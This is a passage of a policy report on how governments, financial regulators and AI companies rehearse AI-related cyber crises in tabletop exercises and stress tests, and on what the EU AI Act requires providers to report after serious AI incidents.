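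RAND Europe ran its exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They published the findings in July 2026. According to Shamir and colleagues, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each session, which followed RAND's "Day After" method and had two turns. The designers based the exercises on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of evidence on AI risks.

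In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Officials could at least press the developer to restrict access to the model and ask it what the criminals were doing.

In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, so its use was harder to monitor. The government could no longer control the attacks by putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer, because criminals could switch to the new model. Being able to switch models helped the attackers here, whereas in the 30-hour outage it would help the payment firms keep working.

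Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. A wave of cyberattacks may be made up of events that a police force or an IT department would each treat as routine, and nobody can say when the wave becomes a matter for the cabinet unless someone has set that point beforehand. Participants therefore wanted governments to agree in advance on when to escalate an AI incident.

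The officials also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was. They had to rely on voluntary risk assessments from its developer, which had an obvious interest in the result. A government in that position may shut down a useful service for little benefit, or leave it running while the attacks continue. Participants concluded that governments need their own technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. This finding calls for some caution because the UK institute, which helped design the exercise, does this kind of evaluation itself. The script may also have influenced the finding by giving officials no trustworthy alternative to the developer's account.

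The officials also had only the facts about the crisis that the developer chose to share. Even an excellent government laboratory would not solve this, because testing a model does not reveal who is misusing it or which organisations they have attacked. Participants suggested using public funding and procurement to obtain more information. For FlowGPT, the funding agreement would have had to include a requirement to share information before the crisis began.

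Public funding could have helped the government get information, but it also gave the government a reason not to act on what it learned. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the state had failed to supervise a company it had promoted, and accepting the political and economic damage of acting against a strategic asset. European governments that want national AI companies may face this conflict in a real incident, and an exercise with an anonymous foreign supplier would not have revealed it.

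Participants judged international cooperation necessary but thought negotiating during the crisis was too slow, so they wanted arrangements between countries that could start working quickly. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Each session had only one cabinet, so the finding about slow negotiations rests on the judgement of experienced officials, not on a negotiation between two real delegations.

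The finding most relevant to cascades, though given less prominence, was that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. They therefore could not decide whom to help first. A government without that assessment is also unlikely to know which organisations depend on an exposed one, such as hospitals that rely on an exposed payment firm. On warning the public, participants thought that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general alarm or silence.

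The same issues dominated all three sessions, which involved between 45 and 60 officials in total, so the problems are less likely to come from one country's institutions or one unusual group. But all three groups used the same script, and a script that pits a government against its own AI champion will lead officials in any country to argue about AI champions. Evidence from other organisers' scenarios is therefore more useful than a fourth session with the same script.

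### Malaysia, NATO and Washington

ISIS Malaysia, a policy institute in Kuala Lumpur, organised an exercise with the US embassy for policymakers, security agencies, regulators and businesses. Its *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* (2026) describes the scenario, a four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation at a politically sensitive time. Participants advised ministers through three increasingly severe phases, from disinformation to disruption of physical systems and then a national crisis.

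The agencies mostly worked alone, although facilitators had told them at the start that they were welcome to coordinate. ISIS Malaysia offers two explanations, and the organisers could not say which was right. Participants may have been sticking to the roles the exercise gave them, which would be a flaw in the exercise, or the agencies may have no working relationships or protocols for coordinating, which would be a flaw in the government. A second run that required two agencies to produce joint advice might show which explanation is right.

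Participants were also unsure what should happen after an investigation, and whether the government's lawyers had to check the results before anyone blamed an attacker. As in Europe, the organisers recommended clearer thresholds, here for attacks that combine disinformation with damage to infrastructure.

ISIS Malaysia also warns that such attacks can spread within hours, while coordination between agencies usually takes days or weeks. This is plausible, but the exercise compressed four weeks of events into one day, so it could not measure how long a real response would take. The organisers acknowledged that time limits had affected the design. Their situation reports could show how broad the attacks were, but left participants little room to adapt.

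NATO's exercise came closer to testing coordination between countries. The American security think tank FDD (2026) describes teams from allied countries facing simultaneous cyberattacks, physical disruption and disinformation. Some participants were in Poland and others joined remotely from home, so they had to work across time zones as they would in a real crisis. They struggled to synchronise their responses. FDD also quotes an assessment that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other", much as the organisers in Malaysia observed.

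Poor coordination is a very common finding in exercises of every kind, so we learn little about AI in particular from seeing it here. The time-zone problem is more specific and more useful, because the 30-hour outage would also involve people working at very different hours.

RAND's American exercises involved larger disasters but a narrower range of participants. Smith and colleagues ran their scenario of a cyberattack by AI agents four times, each time with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about the misuse of AI to create biological threats. The 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally released a virus designed with AI, causing a global pandemic. Although a pandemic affects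 every country and sector, the players were asked how the United States should prepare and respond.

Members of the US Congress also took part in a tabletop exercise in July 2026, weighing responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Facing such choices before a crisis is useful for legislators, but they do not run power grids or hospitals, so an exercise for them is a poor way to find out how failures spread between the two.

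### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies also hold exercises, but little about them is public. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the most likely event is a large cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

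The executives have in mind an event that cascades across several sectors, but much of the planning concerns its political consequences. They expect a public backlash and an attempt in Congress to shut down AI. Curi reports that the planning includes testing worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. It is reasonable for a company that expects to face Congress to get its facts in order, but that preparation does not help a hospital get through an attack on the power supply.

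These accounts were published without scripts, participant lists or results, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the companies spend on technical response, or whether they invite their customers, who would know which services fail when a model stops working. This matters because the developers hold the information that the officials in RAND Europe's exercises lacked.

Even a thorough exercise inside one company would not rehearse the information sharing needed to trace an attack that involves several. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which an attacker allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The attacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Anthropic could have seen that request but not the theft. Two developers and a bank would have had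 to share information to follow the whole attack.

### How many tested spread

An exercise can use a scenario about a worldwide disaster but test only one government's reaction. To test how a failure spreads, the organisers have to make players in different sectors or countries depend on each other's information or decisions. The table applies that standard to the exercises run for or with officials.

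| Exercise | Between sectors | Between countries |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, two exercises (2024) | Possibly: the second included AI companies and infrastructure firms | Unclear: foreign officials attended |
| ANSSI (2025) | Partly: one supplier's products harmed a financial firm and an airport, but players sat in mixed rooms | No: many nationalities, but no national teams |
| RAND, AI agents (2025) | No: one simulated US committee | No |
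| RAND, engineered virus (2026) | No: the focus was US preparation and response | No |
| ISIS Malaysia (2026) | Partly: agencies and businesses could coordinate, but mostly did not | No |
| NATO (2026) | Partly: several kinds of disruption at once | Yes: allied teams had to coordinate |
| US representatives (2026) | No: legislators weighed national responses | No |
| RAND Europe (2026) | No: one cabinet per session | No: officials discussed cooperation without a foreign counterpart |

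Of the eight exercises, only NATO's clearly tested coordination between countries, and its scenario was a hostile campaign, not the failure of an AI service that many countries share. ANSSI's came closest to testing how an incident spreads between sectors. The others mainly tested one government's response or the exchange of information between government and companies. None of the published accounts describes an exercise in which AI suppliers and their customers in two countries, working separately, had to discover that they had the same problem.

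Cost is probably one reason. Another is that most of these organisers wanted to know what leaders would decide about a dangerous model or a hostile state, and a single well-briefed cabinet is enough to test that. As a result, the findings about thresholds and dependence on developers are better supported than any conclusion about how an AI failure would spread.

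## Financial-sector exercises across borders

Financial authorities rehearse international emergencies more often than most other regulators, partly because they have legal powers over the firms involved. A bank's supervisor can inspect it, demand its recovery plans and, in the UK and the EU, require it to let hired testers attack its live systems. These powers help even when an exercise is voluntary, because few banks would want to refuse their own supervisor. By contrast, nobody could order the Californian AI provider, the German payment firm and the French hospital in the 30-hour outage to attend the same exercise.

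Banks pay each other through a small number of shared systems, and a bank waiting for money in the morning may already have promised to pay it to someone else that afternoon. A fault in one country can therefore leave a bank in another short of cash within hours, so central banks had to plan for this kind of spread long before they worried about AI.

Financial institutions' reliance on a few technology suppliers gives authorities a newer reason to hold joint exercises. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises G7 finance ministers and central bank governors, noted that a serious cyber incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions. The damage would depend on what they used the AI for and how easily they could replace it. The group, which also runs the main cross-border exercises in finance, set no rules on the subject.

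### Two G7 rehearsals of a cyberattack

On 17 April 2024, 23 financial authorities from the G7 countries rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack, according to the British government's announcement, *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024). Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market regulators took part, along with private firms. In the scenario, attackers struck financial companies and market infrastructure (the systems that firms use to pay each other and complete trades) in every G7 country. The main aim was to improve how the authorities communicate and coordinate in a crisis.

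The group held another exercise on 18 May 2026, again simulating a large cyberattack across all seven countries. Participants tested improvements from earlier simulations and workshops, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). The group has also adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more consistently, which should make it easier to see whether the authorities are improving. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 cross-border coordination exercise (CBCE)* (2026) lists participants from the same four kinds of public authority as in 2024 but none from private firms.

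Neither exercise was specifically about AI. The announcements contain no findings, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the authorities shared information or which improvements worked.

The scenario may also have made the problem easier to detect, because an attack on all seven countries gives every authority evidence of a crisis at home. If a failure starts with a supplier in one country and spreads to another, officials in the second country may see only an odd pattern of rejected payments and have to work out that the cause lies abroad. The organisers could have tested this by giving each country different information, but they have not said whether they did.

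On 19 May, the day after the exercise, G7 finance ministers meeting in Paris agreed that their experts should exchange more information about frontier AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to the *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026) from Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency.

### Warnings from the FSB and the IMF

On 31 August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to damage confidence across the financial system. He wrote that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of such models. According to Seers (2026), he also raised the issue of the financial sector's dependence on a handful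 of technology companies.

Bailey asked financial firms to prepare for several of them failing at once, or for a failure in technology they share, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. A bank that plans only for its own failure can assume that its backup supplier has capacity for it and that repair engineers are available. Neither assumption is safe when its competitors have the same problem, as happened at hour 25 of the 30-hour exercise.

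Bailey also wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). This means starting with computers that have no software on them, because after a serious attack a bank may be unable to trust any installed program. It would need clean copies of its software and data, and staff who knew the order in which to restore them. It could find out how long this takes only by running a trial rebuild.

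The letter creates no legal duty for banks, and national authorities have to decide what to require. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said it was looking at what more it could do within its mandate. Bailey acknowledged that differences between countries' laws, defences and ability to recover could let an incident that began in one country do damage in another.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warned in October that it expects successful attacks on critical financial institutions or market infrastructure to become more likely as AI improves, according to *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026). In more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers had barely had time to fix a vulnerability before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points from 2025. The figure doesn't measure how much of the increase came from AI. Shared software worries central banks because every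 firm that runs a vulnerable program is exposed until the supplier releases a fix and the firm installs it.

### What ministers agreed in Bangkok

Days later, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to hold tabletop exercises on frontier AI. They met in Bangkok on 15 October 2026, during the IMF's annual meetings, and Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan the next day. The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning* (2026) reported that the ministers' deputies had already been discussing the idea.

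Financial authorities will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and test how they would respond. According to Colliander, a Japanese finance ministry official told Reuters that the authorities would use the results to check existing procedures and revise their crisis manuals.

EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) noted on 17 October that officials had not announced a date for the exercises. InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) reported that the length and scenarios were also unpublished. Private financial firms may take part, depending on the scenario. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the American government may have considerable influence over these decisions.

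An exercise about criminals who use AI would cover only part of the problem that the G7's experts described in 2025. The 30-hour outage involves no attacker, and the difficulty is that payment firms in two countries rent the same model. The planners could cover both by hiding the cause from participants, as RAND did, and having the evidence point first to an attack and then to a faulty update. This would require at least one AI developer to take part, or someone who could play one convincingly.

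### Simulating a whole sector

The G7 exercises mainly test how authorities deal with each other. National regulators have developed three more detailed methods for testing firms, each with a different purpose.

| Method | What participants start with | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector-wide simulation | A common scenario and a timed series of injects | Respond together, contacting each other as they would in a crisis | A record of decisions and messages, with recommendations for the sector |
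| Cyber stress test | A scenario, an impact tolerance and each firm's own data | Model the disruption and the effects of their responses | Estimates from each firm, and common themes from the regulator |
| Threat-led penetration test | Intelligence on likely attackers and a list of critical systems | Let hired testers attack live systems without warning the defenders | A list of weaknesses and a plan to fix them |

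The Bank of England ran sector-wide simulations well before the current concern about AI. In its one-day Waking Shark 2 exercise in 2013, 220 people from 20 institutions, including infrastructure providers and government agencies, responded to a simulated sustained cyberattack, according to ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*. Organisers gave participants news of the attack in stages and watched whom they contacted. The published report on the exercise recommended that one organisation manage the banking sector's communications during an attack.

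That finding is modest, but simulations are good at exposing this kind of gap. Twenty institutions can each have a sensible plan for talking to the public and still contradict one another, and a regulator that read the plans one at a time might not notice.

The Bank has aligned the 2026 edition of SIMEX, its current series of simulations, with a separate stress test on the loss of a cloud provider and other suppliers. If the scenarios are close enough, the Bank will be able to compare firms' calculations in the stress test with what their staff do under pressure in the simulation.

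### Stress tests and impact tolerances

An impact tolerance is the greatest disruption to a service that a firm or regulator is prepared to accept. The Bank introduced it as the time a bank may take to restore a key service, such as payments, after a severe but plausible attack, according to MoneyAge's *Banks to be subjected to ‘cyber stress tests’*. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, expects firms to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due.

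This tolerance would be hard to meet in the 30-hour outage. The model fails at 07:00 Paris time on Tuesday, so a payment firm has at most 17 hours to find another way to screen that day's payments, and less if the payment system closes before midnight. The outage continues for 13 hours after midnight, so a firm with no backup must either miss the deadline or let payments through unscreened.

By contrast, the main disruption from Google's failure in London on 20 October lasted about six hours from early morning, so a bank that cleared its backlog by the evening could have met the tolerance even if its customers had been unable to pay by card all morning. The committee set the tolerance to protect the financial system, and it is a poor measure of harm to individual customers.

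The Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test covered wholesale services, which financial institutions use for large payments and trades among themselves. The Bank asked providers and users of these services to model a cyberattack that affected transaction settlement, and participation was voluntary. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* describes three versions of the scenario: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. Comparing the first two can show how much a firm's decisions depend on knowing the cause, and the longer attack gives second-round effects time to appear.

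Firms were good at modelling scenarios and responding to them, but they did not fully understand the committee's tolerance or how disruption could threaten financial stability. For example, a bank that disconnects from a settlement system to protect itself may leave other banks waiting for money. If it measures only its own losses, it would not discover the harm to those banks.

In the same test, the Bank found that users of wholesale services may also be unable to switch provider because the services are complex and custom-built, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). Unlike the payment firms in the 30-hour outage, many of these users might have no second provider to take over part of the work. The Bank advised them to work out how a disruption would affect them and look for ways to reduce the damage.

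The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran a more demanding test of its own in 2024. It asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack that had got past their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. Twenty-eight of them also had to carry out a real recovery test and receive a visit from supervisors. The ECB concluded that the banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them. It used the results in its regular reviews of each bank and did not publish individual scores.

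Altiorem's *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, which summarises a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), distinguishes tests of the whole financial system from tests of single firms. A supervisor can learn from 109 separate recovery tests that most banks would cope alone, but not what would happen if they all needed help from the same supplier at the same time.

The Bank of England's next test comes closer to that problem. *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the test, which launched in April 2026 and covers the disruption of a cloud provider and other third parties. It will run throughout 2026, with findings due in summer 2027. Google's failure in London happened during the test, so affected firms can check their estimates against a real cloud outage, although that outage was probably much milder than the Bank's scenario.

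### Attacking live systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report technology incidents. Firms that their authorities select must also run threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years.

The firm first lists the systems that support its critical functions, including any that suppliers run, and proposes which functions to test. The authority must approve this scope. A threat intelligence company then studies who might attack the firm and how, and a small control team inside the firm uses the findings to choose at least three attack scenarios. Almost nobody else at the firm knows about the test.

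The testers then spend at least 12 weeks trying to break in and reach agreed targets. They attack live systems, so the control team must be ready to stop them before they cause real damage. Afterwards, testers and defenders go through the attack together to see what the defenders missed. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan. In return, it receives an attestation that authorities in other EU countries can recognise, so a bank that operates in several countries doesn't have to repeat the test in each.

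DORA also allows several financial firms to test a shared supplier together when separate tests could disrupt the supplier's other customers. This could be very useful for AI, because ten banks that rent the same model would learn little from attacking it separately, and the provider would be unlikely to welcome ten attacks. A joint test could show whether someone who broke into the provider could reach all ten banks. It could not show what would happen if the model went down, because testers may not switch off a live service.

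Few results are public. UK regulators run a similar programme called CBEST, and its 2025 findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses", according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. The Swedish financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, has published broader findings on firms' readiness for DORA. Colliander reports that it surveyed 50 banks, insurers, payment institutions and trading venues and found in May 2026 that many did not meet the law's requirements. Weak points included their plans for continuity, crisis management and recovery.

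These failures of basic preparation suggest that an AI-specific test may not be the most urgent need for every firm, because a bank without a working recovery plan will struggle whether a person or an AI agent breaks in.

### Have regulators tested AI specifically?

In January 2026, the British House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, to run AI-specific stress tests. The tests would cover market shocks that automated systems set off, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

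The Bank agreed that such tests would be valuable but did not commit to a separate one. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, wrote that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its existing cyber and operational tests. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs has also published two scenarios that firms can use in their own exercises. Both are severe but plausible, and in both, attackers use new AI tools.

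Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, also described work with other countries on simulating AI agents that trade in financial markets. The researchers want to know when such agents would "herd", or all buy or sell at the same time. If many funds used similar agents, a fall in prices could lead them all to sell, which would push prices down further and prompt more selling. This could happen without a computer failure or an attack, so a test built around outages would miss it.

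The Bank's caution had some basis in the evidence at the time. In April 2026 its Financial Policy Committee judged that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though it warned that the risk could grow quickly. Because that judgement concerned firms' own use of AI, it was not a reason to delay tests of attacks by outsiders, who can use advanced models whether or not banks do.

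Other authorities have mostly asked firms questions or brought them together. The ECB told euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October 2026 for dealing with the heightened threat from new AI models, according to PYMNTS. Finansinspektionen began visiting Swedish firms in the autumn to examine their defences against AI-enabled attacks. Japan's government set up a working group of 36 public and private bodies in May, according to *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026). Later that month the Financial Services Agency asked the firms it supervises to take short-term measures against the changed threat, according to its *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

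None of these is a stress test. A written plan shows what a bank intends to do, and supervisors can visit to check whether it has the staff and equipment to do it. To learn whether several banks' plans depend on the same backup supplier, someone has to compare the plans or run them against the same scenario.

The FSB encourages firms to include AI scenarios in their tests and exercises where appropriate. This is one of the 12 sound practices for adopting AI that it published in October 2026. It intends the practices as a flexible toolkit, not minimum standards.

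### Missing participants and confidential results

Financial regulators can compel banks to take part in exercises, but they have much less power over firms outside the sector. The published lists of participants in the G7 exercises include no power companies, telephone networks or AI developers, although the private firms that took part in 2024 were not named. A bank with excellent backups still can't process payments without electricity or a network connection. The chair of the Single Resolution Board warned in October that disruption to energy or communications can have consequences far beyond the sector where it starts.

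The Bank of England plans to invite institutions it does not regulate to join its stress tests as observers and advisers. An AI developer in that role could correct a mistaken assumption about how its service fails, but the Bank would not be testing the developer's ability to restore the service.

A stronger option is to give financial regulators powers over the suppliers themselves. The UK's "critical third parties" regime lets the Treasury designate a technology company, which brings its services to the financial sector under the regulators' oversight. Breeden confirmed in April 2026, more than a year after the regime began, that the Treasury had not designated any companies. According to Bruce (2026), a Treasury minister told Parliament that the first decisions would come that year but declined to name the companies under consideration. The EU moved faster. Its supervisors designated 19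 suppliers under DORA in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and several telecoms companies, but no specialist AI developer.

The public usually learns little from these exercises. The BIS paper describes disclosure of cyber stress tests as "very restricted", because few authorities publish anything and those that do release limited information. Regulators worry that a detailed account of weaknesses would help attackers. Penetration tests also need secrecy while they are running, because defenders who expected an attack would be unusually alert. Customers who read about a bank's poor result might also withdraw their money, which could cause a crisis even if the weakness had only appeared in a test.

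These are good reasons to withhold the name of a weak bank or the details of a flaw. They are less convincing for the G7 exercises, which were mainly meant to test communication between public authorities. The organisers could publish how many hours authorities in two countries took to realise they were dealing with the same incident, and whether that time fell between 2024 and 2026, without telling an attacker anything useful about a bank's defences.

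## What the EU AI Act requires companies to report

Taking part in a regulator's exercise is voluntary for AI developers, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes two legal duties to report. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps run a water network or ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that sell there, as the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

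A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it. In the 30-hour outage, the Californian company provides the model. If a French software firm built the hospital's referral tool on that model, the firm is the provider of the system and the hospital is its "deployer", or user. One failure can therefore fall under both articles, and the two providers may have to report to different authorities.

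### What applies in December 2026

The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The status of Article 73 is less clear.

Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had taken effect days earlier. It postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, which are in the first three sections of Chapter III. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

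The Omnibus did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which is outside Chapter III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay does not extend to duties outside that chapter. But the postponed sections include the test for deciding which systems are high-risk. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and no system legally counts as one until the test applies. The duty therefore appears to be in force with nothing to apply to. The Commission does not seem to have said whether it reads the law this way.

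Many systems will be exempt from the reporting duty even after the new dates. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly, and new copies of the same design are also exempt. In 2029, a company could therefore still buy recruitment software whose provider has no duty to report its failures. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

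Some countries may also have no authority to receive the reports. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their national authorities by June 2026. Lawmakers cited the late designation of these authorities as one reason for the delay.

### Which harms count

The Act calls a reportable event a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

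- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission had to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025 but did not release a draft until September. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on the draft until 7 November. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version, so the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is still the best indication of how authorities would read the law.

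The draft counts wrong classifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as incidents or malfunctions. An outage and a model that keeps running but gives bad answers therefore both meet the first half of the definition, but whether either is reportable depends on the resulting harm.

Serious harm to health includes an illness or injury that puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Providers should also consider ripple effects on related operations, which is one of the draft's few references to spread. The draft covers interference with fundamental rights only if it is significant and on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system rejects people because of their ethnicity.

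The Act sets no threshold for a "serious" disruption of infrastructure. The draft's examples range from an imminent threat to life to "disruption in social and economic activities", which could describe almost any large outage. But the disruption must also be irreversible, which excludes most outages. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include contaminated water, financial or patient records that nobody can restore, and a power substation that would take years to replace. The 30-hour outage ends when the provider repairs its update, so it would probably not qualify as an infrastructure disruption, however many payment firms it stopped. It could still qualify under another heading if, for example, a late referral seriously harmed a patient.

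The provider must also find a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without it. The link can include another person's decision, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result.

In principle, this test can cover harm that spreads from one organisation to another. If a payment firm's missed payment left a hospital without nurses and a patient died, the death could be traced to the firm's AI system. In practice, someone would have to connect the hospital's staffing problem to the payment firm's software. None of the draft's examples involves a failure that spreads between organisations.

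### From the first report to the fix

The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also sets final deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. These run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, so a provider cannot wait to finish investigating before it reports.

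A provider may send an incomplete report first. Under the draft guidance, a provider that still cannot tell after two days whether a disruption is irreversible should report it anyway. The European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate options for initial, follow-up and final reports. One option is a final report explaining why the event turned out not to be reportable, which should make providers less nervous about reporting early.

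In the initial report, the provider describes what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. It also estimates how many users were affected, lists its first corrective steps and says when it expects to submit its next report. The final report, for which the Act sets no deadline, covers the root cause and whether the provider's risk assessment is still adequate.

The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, but the Act does not make it wait for permission. The draft applies this rule to software updates, configuration changes and edited logs. The rule matters during an outage because engineers usually want to install a fix at once, and the fix might destroy the evidence.

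Under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours and then tell the authority. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer. This helps when a small provider has gone out of business or ignores its customers. The deployer's duty is in the postponed part of the Act.

After receiving a report, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Suppose an AI system ranks an emergency call as low priority and the caller dies. If the ambulance service took a day to tell the provider, and the provider and authority then each took the maximum time allowed, the authority would act 18 days after the service identified the problem. For an irreversible infrastructure failure, the total would be 10 days. These are upper limits, and everyone involved should move faster, but the timetable still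 suits a product recall better than an outage that spreads within hours.

### Avoiding double reporting

Many companies must already report incidents under other EU laws, such as NIS2 for cybersecurity in essential sectors, DORA for finance, and a directive on the resilience of critical infrastructure. If the provider of a system listed in Annex III already has an equivalent duty under another law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices. Article 73 does not cover AI built into cars, aircraft and ships, which have their own safety laws.

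The Commission's draft applies the exception for Annex III systems broadly. The exception covers AI that helps run digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, because those sectors have their own reporting rules. The draft gives the example of a system that decides which areas lose power during a shortage. The provider would have to report discrimination under the AI Act if the system systematically cut off poorer districts, but a citywide blackout that involved no discrimination would fall under the other laws.

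This reading removes most of the reports that the two-day infrastructure deadline seems meant to cover. The draft also goes further than the Act by exempting whole sectors rather than only providers that have an equivalent duty. For example, a software firm that sells a control system to a water company may have no reporting duty under the rules that apply to the water company. If the system failed, the water company would report to its own regulator, but the draft would not require the software firm to tell the AI authority. That authority might then never learn of the defect, even if the firm had sold the same system to utilities in five countries.

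Another passage of the draft suggests the opposite, and the two are hard to reconcile. Under this passage, if a provider learns that a customer has reported a severe disruption under NIS2 and that the provider's AI system caused it, the provider should also treat the disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. The Commission has promised to explain later how the laws overlap.

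### Harm in several countries

Providers report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. If a recruitment system wrongs applicants in both France and Germany, its provider has to report in both. The draft template has space for one country and no field for other affected countries or sectors. A provider could mention them in the description. Otherwise, each authority would receive a report that appeared to describe a problem in its country alone.

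National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if they take no action themselves. The Commission would therefore be the first body able to connect the French and German reports. It has not explained what it would do next. The passage on its role in the draft guidance is a single unfinished line about informing other authorities and an "Alert System".

The Act has a trigger for harm in several countries, called a "widespread infringement". Roughly, this is an unlawful act that harms people's shared interests in at least two member states besides the one where it began or where the company is located. It also covers similar unlawful acts by one operator in at least three member states at once. The provider has two days to report, but only if the event also qualifies as a serious incident, according to the draft. The trigger requires a breach of EU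 law, so it could cover a recruitment system that discriminates in three countries. An accidental outage would not qualify merely by reaching all 27 member states.

The Omnibus changes who receives some incident reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, now has sole charge of many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office also oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of these systems will report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities. AI for critical infrastructure and regulated products generally stays with national authorities, even when its provider also made the model.

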